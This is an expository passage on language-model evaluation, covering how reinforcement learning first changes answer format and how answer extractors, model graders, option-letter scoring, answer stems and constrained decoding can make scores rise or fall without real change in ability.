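In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied the order in which a model changes internally. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO and compared 13 checkpoints, taken at the start and every 50 steps up to step 600. The model earned a reward only for a correct number inside answer tags or a box, as in J = qu.

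They measured strict accuracy, lenient accuracy, and the tag rate, which is the share of outputs with any answer in the rewarded form. The tag rate corresponds to q.

To compare the checkpoints' internal states, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each state as a sum of a few features. Each feature is a direction in the space of states, and many respond to something recognisable, such as a line break. The researchers trained one autoencoder on states from all the checkpoints together, so a given feature means the same thing at every checkpoint.

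About ten features changed substantially. Those that grew responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of LaTeX formulas, paragraph breaks and the starts of new steps, while those that shrank responded to the objects and units in the problems, or to connecting text. The changes were largest near the model's output. The biggest shift at layer 27 was more than four times the biggest at layer 6. This pattern fits a shared choice of layout better than a general change in how the model understands problems.

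About 86% of the total growth in features happened in the first 50 steps, mostly in formatting features. Features related to reasoning changed later. The falling learning rate would concentrate change at the beginning, but it can't explain much of the effect. If the rate followed a cosine curve over all 600 steps, the first 50 would account for only about 17% of the learning rate summed over the run.

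The checkpoints are too far apart to show the switch. The first one after the start is at step 50, and most of the change had already happened by then. The run supports the conclusion that the format changed first over hundreds of steps, but the format and the answers could still have changed together within the first 50.

#### Adding the format without training

Du, Tang and colleagues then tested whether the features cause the gain. They took the model from before reinforcement learning and added the directions of the amplified features to its internal state as it wrote, a method called steering. The table compares the best steering strength with reinforcement learning and also includes a longer run.

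| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Tag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Same model with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Starting point of the longer run | 5.0% | 30.0% | 10.8% |
| After 2,000 further steps | 40.8% | 40.8% | 98.3% |

Steering matched the trained model on strict accuracy and tag rate, and random directions didn't have the same effect. At twice the best dose, the model got almost nothing right under strict or lenient scoring. In an earlier analysis, the researchers used large doses and only the lenient score, and wrongly concluded that steering was useless or harmful.

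According to the abstract, steering recovers around 80% of the "performance gain", but none of the results in the table gives that number. Steering raised strict accuracy by 14.2 points and reinforcement learning raised it by 12.5, so steering recovered about 114% of the strict gain. It recovered 115% of the gain in tag rate and about 175% of the gain in lenient accuracy, where both gains are tiny. The paper doesn't specify which accuracy the 80% refers to. Strict accuracy is the natural reading, because the experiment aims to reproduce the gain in readable answers. The figure does not mean that steering supplied 80% of an improvement in reasoning.

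If format and correctness are independent, as the formula assumes, strict accuracy should equal lenient accuracy times the tag rate. For the steered model, that product is 20.0% and the measured value is 19.2%. Before training, the product is 2.5%, half the measured 5.0%. The confidence intervals imply a test of 120 problems, so the model before training tagged 11 answers and got 6 of them (55%) right, compared with a lenient accuracy of 27.5% on all problems. With so few tagged answers, the difference could be luck, but the model may also have tagged its answers mainly on easy problems.

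#### Whether the answers improved later

The longer run is the best evidence that correctness improved later. Du, Tang and colleagues found that the first run had levelled off because of its falling learning rate. They restarted training with a constant rate, and lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% over 2,000 steps. By the end, strict and lenient accuracy were equal, so the strict extractor was no longer missing correct answers because of their format.

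The 10.8-point rise is 13 more correct answers out of 120. Treating the two scores as independent samples gives a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so the gain is plausible but uncertain. The starting point is also unclear. The text describes a restart from the plateau, but the results table labels the starting row "base", and that row's tag rate of 10.8% is close to the original model's and far below the 53.3% at the end of the first run. If training started from the original model, the 10.8 points are the gain over all of training and are weak evidence of what happened after the format had settled.

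*Learning on the Job* (2025), a study of task-specific reinforcement learning, proposes a way to detect such a gain from strict scores alone, without a lenient extractor. The method assumes that a badly formed response is no more likely to rest on correct reasoning than a well-formed one. True correctness is then at most u, the strict accuracy divided by the share of well-formed responses. Since the strict score after training can't exceed true correctness, the improvement is at least that score minus the value of u before training. Qwen3-8B still improved substantially on a measure of this kind.

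For the longer run, however, the initial u is 5.0/10.8, or 46%, and the final strict score is 40.8%. The bound therefore does not guarantee any improvement, although lenient accuracy rose by almost 11 points. The method is conservative by design and can miss a real gain when the few readable outputs at the start are unusually good.

Du, Tang and colleagues also tested whether the model could already solve the newly solved problems before reinforcement learning. They used another model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and picked the 29 GSM8K problems that it got wrong before training and right afterwards when it always chose the most probable next token. They then let the untrained version try each problem 64 times with random sampling, and it solved all 29 at least once. A single attempt succeeded 23.5% of the time on average, and eight attempts solved 78% of the problems.

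The model could already find these solutions, and training made it find them more reliably. That is less than a new ability but more than a new answer format, since a dependable answer is more useful than one success in four. Some of the 64 attempts may also have reached the right number through faulty reasoning, as Wen and colleagues warn.

A final experiment suggests that arithmetic is harder to add to a model than formatting. Removing a small set of features linked to arithmetic from the trained model lowered its lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than one point. But setting the arithmetic features to a chosen level in the original model recovered only 6 points, whereas reinforcement learning added about 34. These features stayed active throughout the trained model's working but faded during the original model's.

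### Progress behind a flat score

So far the danger has been that the score rises while the answers change little, but the opposite also happens. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B from throughout pretraining and gave each 500 steps of reinforcement learning on computer-generated arithmetic word problems. They then tested the trained models on 200 other problems with a fairly lenient answer extractor.

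Two checkpoints, taken after 462 billion and 839 billion tokens, both scored 3.5% before they were trained with rewards for correct answers. After that training, the four runs from the earlier checkpoint scored between 3.5% and 8.5%, and the four from the later one scored 16.5%, 19.5%, 33.5% and 55.0%. Even the worst run from the later checkpoint scored about twice as high as the best from the earlier one, so the difference doesn't depend on picking a lucky run. Between the two checkpoints, the model had changed in a useful way that the initial scores didn't show.

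It is harder to tell what had changed. The equal scores come from the models' most probable outputs, but reinforcement learning uses random samples. If both models had also been right on 3.5% of their samples, only about 13% of the groups of four used in training would have contained a correct answer, and the model would have learned nothing from the rest. A later checkpoint with slightly more correct samples would have had many more groups to learn from.

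The extractor may also have missed correct answers before reinforcement learning. Some of these models answer the question and then invent another one, and the extractor can pick up a number from the invented part. At the last checkpoint of pretraining, accuracy was 2.5% under the usual extraction rule and 41.5% when Mao and colleagues ignored everything after the next "Question:". Reinforcement learning with correct rewards raised that checkpoint's accuracy to 82% on average, so about half of the apparent gain of almost 80 points came from correct answers the model was already giving. The same extraction error may also explain the low scores of the two earlier checkpoints.

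#### Training with random rewards

Most of the study uses random rewards, as *Spurious Rewards* did. These rewards contain no information about correctness or format, so they don't push the model towards the format that a strict extractor reads. Even so, 15 of 96 random-reward runs ended above 50% under the lenient extractor. All 96 runs started from the next stage of training, which has more mathematics in its data.

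All 15 scored below 50% under the strict extractor, which requires a line containing only four hash marks and a number, and 11 scored 0%. One had a lenient score of 89.5%, and 98% of its outputs contained an answer marker, but none had a correct answer on a line of the required form. A researcher using only the strict extractor would have missed one of the largest improvements in the study.

A related run shows that such an extractor can miss correct answers. After random-reward training on unrelated exam questions, the model scored 86.5% under lenient reading and zero under strict reading. Asked how much change Victor gets after paying with $84 for three pages at $8 each, it worked out the cost as $24 and wrote that he gets "84 - 24 = $60 in change". This answer is correct but lacks the hash marks that strict reading requires.

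The two scores can move in opposite directions. In a separate experiment, Mao and colleagues trained copies of a checkpoint from early in the second stage on stored responses with random rewards. Over 16 runs that used the model's own responses, average lenient accuracy rose from 13.5% to 27.2%, while strict accuracy fell from 7.0% to 2.8%. Lenient accuracy rose more, from 14.5% to 39.3%, when text after the next "Question:" was ignored, so a change in how often the model invents new questions doesn't explain the lenient gain.

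The last pretraining checkpoint reacted differently to the same responses and rewards. Its usual score rose from 2.5% to 5.4%, but its accuracy fell from 41.5% to 21.2% when only the text before the next "Question:" was scored. A nearly flat score can therefore hide a large loss as well as progress.

Random-reward runs are also very unstable. Of the 96 runs, 35 reached 50% in a scheduled test, but only 15 were still at that level at the end. The average change in score ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, depending on the starting checkpoint. A large gain in one random-reward run is therefore weak evidence of what the model will do in another.

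A test without arithmetic helps separate learning the format from learning the answers. Mao and colleagues gave the checkpoints eight facts about invented people and cities and asked where someone lived. The checkpoint from 462 billion tokens, which had barely improved at arithmetic, scored 3.0% on these questions. Naming one of the four cities at random would have scored 25%, so most of its outputs probably contained no city that the extractor could read. With random rewards, the best of eight runs reached 26.0%, about what a model would score if it had learned to name a city but not the right one. With correct rewards, both runs reached at least 97%. Learning to name a city in a readable form could account for about the first 20 points of that rise, but probably not for the remaining 70 or so.

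## How extraction rules misread answers in both directions

Lenient extractors usually find more right answers than strict ones, so researchers often use them to check a suspicious jump. But these extractors can still miss a right answer written in a form the programmer didn't foresee, or credit a model with an answer it never gave. False credit is harder to notice, because people usually don't read the outputs unless a score looks too low.

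### Five common rules

The table gives invented examples of both errors for five common rules.

| Rule | Right answer it misses | Wrong answer it credits |
|---|---|---|
| Last number | "She earns $18 a day, 7 days a week." (key: 18) | "She earns $16 a day, not $18." (key: 18) |
| Last option letter | "The answer is B. D ignores friction." (key: B) | The same response (key: D) |
| Letter after "the answer is" | "So it has to be B." (key: B) | "It looks as if the answer is C, but the units don't match, so B." (key: C) |
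| Box first, otherwise last number | "Each tray holds `\boxed{12}` eggs, so two hold 24." (key: 24) | "That gives `\boxed{12}`. No, I forgot one, so 13." (key: 12) |
| Symbolic comparison | "three quarters" (key: 3/4) | "0.333333", when the question asks for an exact fraction (key: 1/3) |

Taking the last match makes sense for models that correct themselves, but it fails when a model keeps writing after it has answered. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared five extraction rules on reasoning models, which write long working before they answer. In one output from Qwen3-32B, the last single capital letter was a C that stood for a unit of measurement, and the last-match rule extracted it as option C. Rules that search for phrases such as "the correct answer is" are less reliable on questions that ask which statement is not correct, because the working may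 call several options correct.

These errors can change which model comes out ahead. On MMLU, a rule that required an exact phrase ranked Qwen3-8B above the 14B and 32B versions, while a rule that accepted more phrases ranked the 14B model first and the 8B model last. On GSM8K, the lenient rule from a widely used evaluation toolkit scored Qwen3-32B at 33.3% and R1-Qwen3-8B, a model a quarter of its size, at 85.1%. When Jo and colleagues asked for a set format and extracted answers in that format, the scores were 93.5% and 85.8%. The different prompt produced new outputs, but the lenient rule had clearly failed on Qwen3-32B and worked well on R1-Qwen3-8B.

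Number formats cause errors too. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained models to reason in Greek, where 17.500 means seventeen thousand five hundred and 3,5 means three and a half. Their code deleted commas and treated the point as a decimal point. It turned a correct 17.500 into 17.5, and it would turn 3,5 into 35, which could match the answer key by accident. The code marked only five correct answers out of 1,100 as wrong, but tests in English would not have revealed the problem.

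### Missed answers on the Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, ran a public ranking of them called the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 2023 it added DROP, a benchmark that asks models to count, sort or calculate with facts from a paragraph. Most models scored below 10 out of 100, including many that did well on other benchmarks. In a post titled *Open LLM Leaderboard*, Hugging Face traced the low scores to how the evaluation code processed numbers and where it stopped the models' output.

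Many models wrote the right number, left a blank line and began inventing another passage, imitating the solved examples in the prompt. The scoring code recognised a number only if an ordinary space followed it. It converted the answer key's "10" to "10.0" but left the model's "10" unchanged, because a line break rather than a space separated it from the word "Passage", so the two no longer matched. A user had reported a similar output from Mistral 7B in Hugging Face's discussion thread *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (2023).

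The code also ended each output at the first full stop, so an answer of 12.25 became 12, and no model scored on any question with a decimal answer. Stronger models copied the format of the examples, which had no full stop after the answer, so they continued into an invented question and lost marks for the extra words. A model that had just learned to follow the examples could have seemed to get worse on a training curve.

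Hugging Face tried cutting the stored outputs at the first line break instead. The DROP scores then agreed much better with the other benchmarks, but this couldn't restore digits that were missing because generation had stopped too early. Fixing the scores properly would have meant rerunning more than half of the examples, so Hugging Face removed DROP from the leaderboard. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, the GSM8K test had a similar fault: its code stopped generation at a colon, which unfairly lowered the scores of many wordy models.

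The leaderboard's later mathematics test used 1,324 of the hardest problems from the MATH benchmark. Models had to write "Final answer is", then the answer, then "I hope it is correct." The prompt included five examples of this format, but some models still ended their responses differently. Hugging Face replaced the old extraction rule with Math-Verify and rescored all 3,751 submitted models (*Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify*, 2025).

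The average score rose by only 4.66 points, or 61 problems, but the gains were very uneven. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled. Scores for DeepSeek models almost tripled, because these models usually boxed their answers and the old code couldn't extract them. Some models gained nearly 90 points on the algebra sections, and many moved up 200 places or more overall. Under the old code, a researcher who fine-tuned a DeepSeek model to use the required sentence could have reported a huge improvement in mathematics.

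The old code probably could also mark wrong answers correct. It read the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 as just 0. If it read the answer key the same way, any other equation ending in "= 0" would have counted as correct. Math-Verify may also make mistakes, since Hugging Face lists its reading of a boxed 41 as 4, though this could be a typo. The post reports how many points models gained, but not how many wrong answers Math-Verify marked correct. The new scores are very likely more accurate, but the increase alone doesn't prove it.

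### Missed answers from frontier models

Much stronger models still lose points this way. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) tested models on new problems from the International Linguistics Olympiad, where contestants work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few examples. Each task required a list of answers. The scoring code compared each list with the answer key by position, so one missing or extra line could make it mark every later answer wrong.

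The researchers then applied light parsing, which removed item labels and formatting marks and repaired lists that a model had put on a single line. The score combines exact matches with character overlap between the answer and the key.

| Model | Score before parsing | Score after parsing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.0 | 75.1 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 49.6 | 56.4 |
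| Kimi K2.6 | 45.2 | 45.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 30.5 | 45.0 |

Without parsing, GLM-5.2 appears to be far behind Kimi K2.6, but parsing brings them level. Parsing also moved Gemini above GPT 5.6 Sol into second place. Sánchez and colleagues sent only the top two frontier models to the olympiad's own jury, so the jury graded Gemini, giving it marks equivalent to a silver medal, but not GPT 5.6 Sol.

Light parsing of this kind is fairly safe because it mostly removes extra text or formatting around an answer the model has already put in the answer section. The more serious false credit arises when a parser has to choose among several candidate answers in a page of prose, which light parsing doesn't have to do.

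### A false advantage of 29.8 points

Kirouane and Petrocheilos had to withdraw a result because of how their scorer extracted answers. Their prompt asked the model to write "The answer is" and a letter on a new line, but the scorer took the last option mentioned anywhere in the response. If a model gave its answer and then explained why the other options were wrong, the scorer recorded one of the rejected options as the answer.

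This hurt the original model more than the fine-tuned one because the original wrote more. In a separate comparison on 1,000 questions, the median length of the reasoning was 1,010 words for the original model and 150 for a fine-tuned version. On one test, the rule gave the fine-tuned model a false advantage of 29.8 points, about 18 times the standard error.

A scorer that takes the last option mentioned as the answer lowers a model's score more when the model is more accurate. Suppose a model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly and always ends by rejecting the other three options in random order. The scorer marks all of its right answers wrong. When the model's answer is wrong, the last option it rejects is the right one a third of the time, so the model scores about 7%. A model with the same knowledge that stops after its answer scores 80%.

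Anchoring removed the artifact. An anchored extractor looks for the requested line first, wherever it appears, and searches the rest of the text only if that line is missing, so what the model writes after its answer makes no difference. Kirouane and Petrocheilos plot the corrected effect at zero, but they note that this shows the artifact was removed and that they didn't measure what remained.

Anchoring works only if the model writes the line. The fine-tuned Qwen model left it out of 18.2% of its responses to mathematics questions, compared with 3.3% for the original. The fine-tuned model's accuracy was 83.3%, and the original's was 92.9%. Among responses that contained the line, however, they scored 95.8% and 96.0%, so nearly the whole gap comes from responses without it. The extractor may have misread those responses, or the model may have skipped the line mostly when it was failing anyway.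 The scores alone don't show which, but reading a few dozen of the responses probably would.

### Language models as extractors

A language model can read an answer in almost any wording, so it could replace fixed patterns for extracting answers. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) tested xFinder, a pair of language models trained for this task. They collected responses from eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and four annotators marked the intended answer in 1,000 of these responses. The table shows agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and is 100 when two readers always agree. Accuracy is on a corrected version of MMLU.

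| Prompt | Agreement with humans, fixed patterns | Agreement with humans, larger xFinder | Accuracy by fixed patterns | Accuracy by xFinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a set answer format | 97.9 | 98.4 | 57.7% | 58.0% |
| Leaves the format open | 90.7 | 95.8 | 57.8% | 59.7% |
| Asks for reasoning first | 84.3 | 89.7 | 57.6% | 60.3% |

When answers were extracted with fixed patterns, reasoning didn't improve these models' accuracy over the set format, but with xFinder it raised accuracy by 2.3 points. The patterns found no answer in 8.2% of the reasoned responses, compared with 0.6% of those in the set format, which can easily explain why the improvement didn't show up in the pattern-based scores.

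xFinder makes mistakes in the other direction. When it disagreed with the annotators, it had usually assigned an answer to a response in which they saw no valid one. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 responses whose reasoning supported one option and whose conclusion gave another, and 1,000 more that argued for several options. The larger xFinder model recognised only 1.9% of the contradictory responses and 10.9% of those with several answers as invalid.

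It can also answer the question itself. In another test, the researchers deliberately wrote responses that didn't settle on any option. On one version of these responses, for ARC-Challenge questions, the larger xFinder chose an option for 67.6% of them, and 82.3% of its choices were correct. A model that never committed to an answer would therefore have scored about 56%. On a different version, the smaller xFinder chose an option for 96.8% of the responses, but only 23.2% of its choices were correct, about the rate of guessing.

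The researchers designed these responses to mislead xFinder, so ordinary outputs should cause fewer errors. But early checkpoints often produce rambling text with no clear answer, and they would look much more capable than they are if the language model extracting their answers solved the questions itself. Hiding the answer key, as Lyu did, doesn't prevent this, because a capable model can work out the answer without it. The one-example experiment showed little sign of this problem. QwQ-32B marked about as many of the untrained model's answers correct as the ordinary extractor did, and it would probably have marked far more correct if it had been solving the problems itself.

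A language model used to compare answers with the key can also misgrade them. Jo and colleagues had five language models grade the same R1-Llama-8B answers to TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions. Measured accuracy was between 17.7% and 19.4% with three of the graders, but 1.3% with Qwen3-32B and 93.1% with R1-Llama-8B. In a sample of 100 of Qwen3-32B's own answers, people judged 51 correct, while Qwen3-32B as grader accepted only 8. Qwen3-32B was the largest of the five graders, so a larger model does not necessarily grade more accurately.

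### When extraction errors create a false gain

Every extractor makes some errors. For an apparent onset, what matters is whether the errors change during training. Let the true score be the share of responses whose committed answer is right, and the bias be the measured score minus the true score. The bias equals the share of responses that the extractor wrongly credits minus the share whose right answer it misses. Subtracting the scores at the start of training from those at the end gives

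measured gain − true gain = final bias − initial bias.

If the extractor's score is 10 points too low at both checkpoints, the bias cancels and the measured gain is exact. But suppose the bias shrinks while the true score rises from 40% to 50%. At the first checkpoint, the extractor misses right answers in 20% of all responses and wrongly credits 2%, so the bias is −18 points and the measured score is 22%. At the second, it misses 3% and wrongly credits 1%, so the bias is −2 points and the measured score is 48%. The measured gain is 26 points, 16 more than the true gain.

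Constant error rates don't give a constant bias, but they can't create an onset either. If the extractor always misses a fraction m of the right answers and credits a fraction a of the wrong ones, then

measured gain = (1 − m − a) × true gain.

If the error rates m and a stay at 20% and 5%, a true gain of 10 points appears as 7.5, and a true gain of zero appears as zero. So if the score rises suddenly but the answers haven't improved, the error rates must have changed.

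Training easily changes extraction errors because it changes how models write. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's study, reinforcement learning cut the share of responses without the requested line from 24% to 2.5%. If searching the rest of the text missed a correct answer in a third of those responses, the bias would shrink from −8 points to about −0.8, and training would seem to add about 7 points even under the anchored extractor. The same kind of shrinking bias affected SmolLM2's lenient scores on the newly written arithmetic problems.

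The bias can also hide progress. In the linguistics olympiad, the best entry from the open competition, built on a 14-billion-parameter model, scored 19.8 automatically and 5.9 with the jury. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 75.1 and 79.5. The gap between them was 55.3 points on the automatic score and 73.6 with the jury. Extraction explains only part of this difference, because Sánchez and colleagues' automatic score gives partial credit for matching characters and the jury also marked explanations. Still, if a model improved from the lower level to the higher one, the automatic score would show about 18 points less progress than the jury's.

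An extractor's bias can change even when its extraction rate doesn't. A rule that takes the last option letter may find a letter in every response throughout training. If the model learns to stop after its answer, the score jumps while the extraction rate stays at 100%. Detecting this requires reading responses from both checkpoints, including those where the extractor found an answer, as the annotators in the GSM8K study did. The samples needn't be huge. If the extractor misses right answers in 10% of the early responses and 2% of the late ones, and makes no other errors, reading 200 from each checkpoint estimates the 8-point change in bias to within about 5 points either way.

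## Making the model answer in a fixed form: option scoring and answer stems

An evaluator can avoid extraction errors by not letting the model answer in free text. In a constrained-answer check, the evaluator compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers, writes the start of the answer line for the model, or blocks every output that breaks the required form. These checks can detect knowledge in an early checkpoint that never uses the requested format. But they also return an answer when the model would otherwise have written something quite different.

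### How the checks work

The simplest check compares the probabilities of the option letters, as multiple-choice scoring often does, at the first token of the model's reply.

Suppose the question is which gas plants absorb for photosynthesis, and the options are A oxygen, B carbon dioxide, C nitrogen and D helium. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Next token | At the start of the reply | Rescaled over the four letters | After "The correct option is" |
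|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9% | 45% | 8% |
| B | 0.6% | 30% | 80% |
| C | 0.3% | 15% | 4% |
| D | 0.2% | 10% | 2% |
| Anything else | 98% | discarded | 6% |

At the start of the reply, the four letters together have only 2% of the probability. The scoring code discards the other 98%, rescales the letters to add up to 100%, and records the wrong answer A with an apparent confidence of 45%. The model would almost certainly have begun with another word, such as "Plants", and might well have then named carbon dioxide. Even the 0.9% for A may not reflect a choice of option A, because "A" could be the first word of "A plant takes in carbon dioxide".

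The last column uses an answer stem. The evaluator puts "The correct option is" at the start of the model's reply, and the model continues as if it had written those words. A letter is now the natural next token, so the four letters together get 94% of the probability, and B is the most likely of them.

Cloze scoring compares the probabilities of whole answer texts, so it doesn't need option letters, but it does need a correction for length. If "oxygen" is one token with a probability of 1%, and "carbon dioxide" is two tokens with probabilities of 1.5% and 60%, the longer answer has a total probability of 0.9% and ranks just below "oxygen". Correcting for length by taking the geometric mean per token gives 9.5% for "carbon dioxide" and still 1% for "oxygen". This can overcorrect, because a wrong option such as "carbon monoxide" would also benefit from having a second word that is easy to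 predict from the first.

Restricted decoding lets the model write, but sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero at each step and rescales the rest. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, work out what this does to accuracy. If Z is the total probability of the permitted tokens at one step, each permitted token's probability is divided by Z. Over a whole answer,

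restricted probability of the correct answer = original probability / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T),

where T is the number of tokens in the answer. No Z can exceed 1, so expected accuracy can't fall, provided that the rules permit the correct answer and that the prompt and the reasoning before the answer stay the same. In one of their tests, models had to join the last letters of several names. Restricting only the step that turned finished reasoning into an answer raised accuracy by 3 to 6 points for six Qwen models.

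The same guarantee holds for a model that can only guess. If such a model assigns 0.5% probability to each of the four answer letters and 98% to prose, restricting it to the letters raises its accuracy from 0.5% to 25%.

Restricted decoding can also produce a complete answer that is very unlikely under the model. Suppose that the permitted answers are 3 and 1/2, and that the model's first-token probabilities are 30% for "3" and 60% for "1", because 10 is its likely answer. After "1", the probability of a slash is only 1%. The complete answer 3 is therefore 50 times as likely as 1/2, but the program chooses "1" because it is the more likely first token, and then forces the model to finish with "/2".

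### When the scored letter differs from the written answer

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the option letter most likely to start each model's reply with the option the model chose in its written reply. It tested six chat models, whose replies often begin with a word such as "Sure". On MMLU, the two choices differed on 51.4% of questions for Llama-2-7B, whose accuracy was 34.9% by first letter and 41.0% by written answer. For the three Mistral models, the choices differed on 9% to 15% of questions, and the two accuracies were within a point of each other.

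The letters were also sensitive to the prompt. When a sample question in the prompt ended with "Answer: C", Llama-2-70B's first letter on opinion questions was C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were more evenly spread. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found written answers more stable under changes to the prompt, except for a Mistral model whose letters and written answers usually agreed. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used written replies as its main measure of simulated survey opinions, partly because letter scores favour certain positions and leave no text to check.

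Scoring written answers can also underestimate a model. Llama-2-7B failed MMLU's moral scenarios section when it had to write its answers because it refused every question, but it could still be scored on the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters.

A stem can correct much of the mismatch. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) tested eight instruction-tuned models on 14 benchmarks, with and without the stem "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". The average gain ranged from 1.8 points for Ministral-8B to 25.9 for Gemma-2-9B. On MMLU, Gemma-2-9B rose from 33.9% to 72.1%, although an instruction in the prompt had already raised it to 70.2%. Some scores fell, including Gemma-7B's on Moral Stories, a test of moral decisions, which dropped from 77.5% to 64.3%.

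First-letter scoring can therefore make a new ability seem to appear even when no extractor is used. Training that only taught Gemma-2-9B to begin its replies with the chosen letter could raise its MMLU score by 38 points. The extraction rate would be 100% throughout, so an evaluator would have to check the option mass (the total probability the model assigns to the options) to notice the change in format.

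### How much probability lies outside the options

*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures option mass on a prompt that contains two questions. The prompt starts with a short note about a passage and a multiple-choice question, both quoted, including the instruction to answer with A, B, C or D. The second question is how many of 100 readers who saw only the note would answer correctly, with the options 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The scoring code compares these five numbers at the first token of the reply.

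They ran seven released models on the same 64 items, then repeated the test with the stem "Out of 100 such readers, about".

| Model | Median mass on the five numbers | Items where a letter was likeliest | Median mass with the stem | Items still below half with the stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | under 0.00001% | 98% | 99.9% | 2 of 64 |
| Qwen3-8B | under 0.00001% | 95% | over 99.9% | 0 |
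| Qwen3-14B | under 0.00001% | 97% | over 99.9% | 0 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.06% | 98% | 93% | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0003% | 47% | 99% | 7 of 64 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.01% | 0% | 53% | 5 of 64 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 39% | 72% | 89% | 0 |

The Qwen models were answering the quoted question first. In one example, Qwen3-4B's whole reply was "A" followed by "50" on the next line, so it gave a forecast, but after the position the code scored. When Guo and colleagues deleted the instruction to answer with a letter, the three Qwen models stopped putting a letter first.

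The prompt templates for Mistral and Falcon left out the space before the reply, so the most likely next token was often a space or, for Falcon, a line break. Adding the missing space made a digit the most likely token on nearly every item.

The stem raised the median probability on the five numbers above half for all seven models, but it worked poorly for Falcon. About 47% of Falcon's probability still fell outside the five numbers, and none of the five ever received more than about 31%. On Mistral's worst item, the five numbers together received only 0.2% of the probability.

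The stem also didn't make the forecasts good. On 240 passages, Guo and colleagues compared the forecasts with whether a reader model answered correctly. They calculated how often a passage the reader got right had a higher forecast than one it got wrong, where 50% is chance. For the three smaller Qwen models, this rate rose from 49% without the stem to 62% with it. But the average squared error was 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.250 from forecasting 50% every time.

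A ranking can still be informative when option mass is low. In a separate reading test, Guo and colleagues scored the four letters with a space in front, a form that the model almost never wrote at that point. Together, the letters typically held less than a billionth of one per cent of the probability. Yet the most likely one was correct on 97.5% of the questions whose answer was in the note, compared with 98.3% without the space. So in the photosynthesis example, the 2% means that the letters are a poor guide to what the model would write, but their ranking may still reflect some of what it has learned.

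High option mass can be misleading too. Adding a space before each of five numerical ratings raised their mass on Qwen3-4B from 0.001% to 99.4%. But all five ratings then began with the same space token, so scoring them by their first token gave them all the same score.

### Letters and whole answers on 22 models

A model that can answer by letter on one benchmark may still do badly that way on another. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models from the Qwen3, Llama and Mistral families with both kinds of scoring, without solved examples. The table shows average accuracy on five of their eight benchmarks.

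| Benchmark | Task | Letters | Whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | School science questions | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| MMLU | Questions on 57 subjects | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| HellaSwag | Choose how a description continues | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA | Choose how to do an everyday physical task | 60.3% | 78.0% |
| WinoGrande | Fill a gap by working out what a sentence refers to | 58.1% | 65.6% |

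Random guessing among HellaSwag's four endings would score 25%, so an evaluator who used only letters would conclude that these models had little idea how everyday scenes continue. A general inability to use letters can't explain the HellaSwag result, since the same models averaged 63.6% with letters on MMLU. Lee, Jung and colleagues suggest that scoring whole endings is closer to what models do in pretraining, while science questions more often depend on comparing the options.

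Solved examples in the prompt helped most with the weaker form of scoring, but even with ten examples, it often still did worse than the better form.

The researchers also trained a classifier to choose the form for each question and reported large gains, including 28 points on WinoGrande for Qwen3-0.6B. I am wary of them because the classifier's input includes the position of the correct answer. If a model tends to answer A, the classifier could learn to choose the letter form whenever A is correct.

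### Forcing an answer before the reasoning is finished

The guarantee from Nguyen and colleagues assumes the reasoning stays the same, but a fixed form often leaves no room for reasoning. A model that multiplies two large numbers in several written steps may be unable to get the product in a single token. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that a rigid output format can take away a small model's scratchpad and produce a "wrong answer, valid schema".

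*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured how much accuracy models lose when asked for a format, and how much they lose when restricted decoding enforces it. On mathematics, science and logic problems, asking six open-weight models for formats such as JSON lowered their accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, compared with 1.6 for restricted decoding. Letting the models answer freely and then reformat the answer recovered most of the loss. Three newer commercial models lost little or nothing when asked for a format.

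The loss can be much larger when an evaluator interrupts the reasoning. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, cut off models' written working after the first 10%. They then either added "Therefore, the final answer is `\boxed{`" to force an immediate answer, or let the model continue freely from the same point eight times. The table compares their results on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

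| Model | MATH-500, continued freely | MATH-500, forced | GPQA-Diamond, continued freely | GPQA-Diamond, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking mode | 75% | 34% | 73% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B, no thinking mode | 74% | 21% | 60% | 34% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 22% | 82% | 19% |

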